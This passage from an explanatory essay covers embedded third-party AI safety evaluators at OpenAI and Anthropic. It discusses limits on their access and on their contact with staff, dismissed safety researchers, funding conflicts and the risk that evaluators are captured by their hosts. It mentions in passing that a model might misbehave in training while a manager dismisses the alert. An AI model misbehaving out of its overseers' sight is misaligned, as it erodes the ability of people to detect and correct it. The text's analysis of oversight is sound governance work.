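| Transluce | Assess the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests over six weeks | Can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

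These are useful projects. METR can set its own priorities within the run, and OpenAI can't remove an Apollo finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can also say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something and how that limits its conclusions. But the assessors have much less access than an employee, and none of the four is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. An assessor could find that a model misbehaved in training without learning that a manager had dismissed an alert about it.

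The rules on talking to staff are particularly important for organisational silence. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. An engineer with a private worry about a test would therefore have to let the company know they wanted to talk. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

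The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed consider the terms a retreat from Altman's pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, says that in his last week he watched outside assessors negotiate for small improvements in access, and that no colleague could explain why they had to negotiate after such a public promise. He is in a dispute with the company, but the published terms support his main point. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI linking the programme to the White House accord, which required much less than Altman had promised.

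Even with better access, evaluators may depend on the developer for money. Anthropic will directly fund the work of its first named embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already had a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators had published an open letter against such commercial ties. Accenture may do honest work, but a team that finds something embarrassing would risk the firm's other business with Anthropic as well as the evaluation contract. Evaluators that refuse developers' money avoid this conflict, but small non-profits then have to find other funding. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, says in CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that the field needs a viable business model.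 A public body could fund evaluators through a levy on developers, without letting the developers choose their assessors.

Even unpaid evaluators can be captured, because after months in the same office they may come to share their hosts' view of what is normal. Rotating staff would help, and a fixed term that the company can't cut short would make evaluators less anxious about losing access. Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the inspectors whom regulators place inside large banks. But those inspectors work for an authority that can penalise the bank, and the bank can't send them away. METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it.
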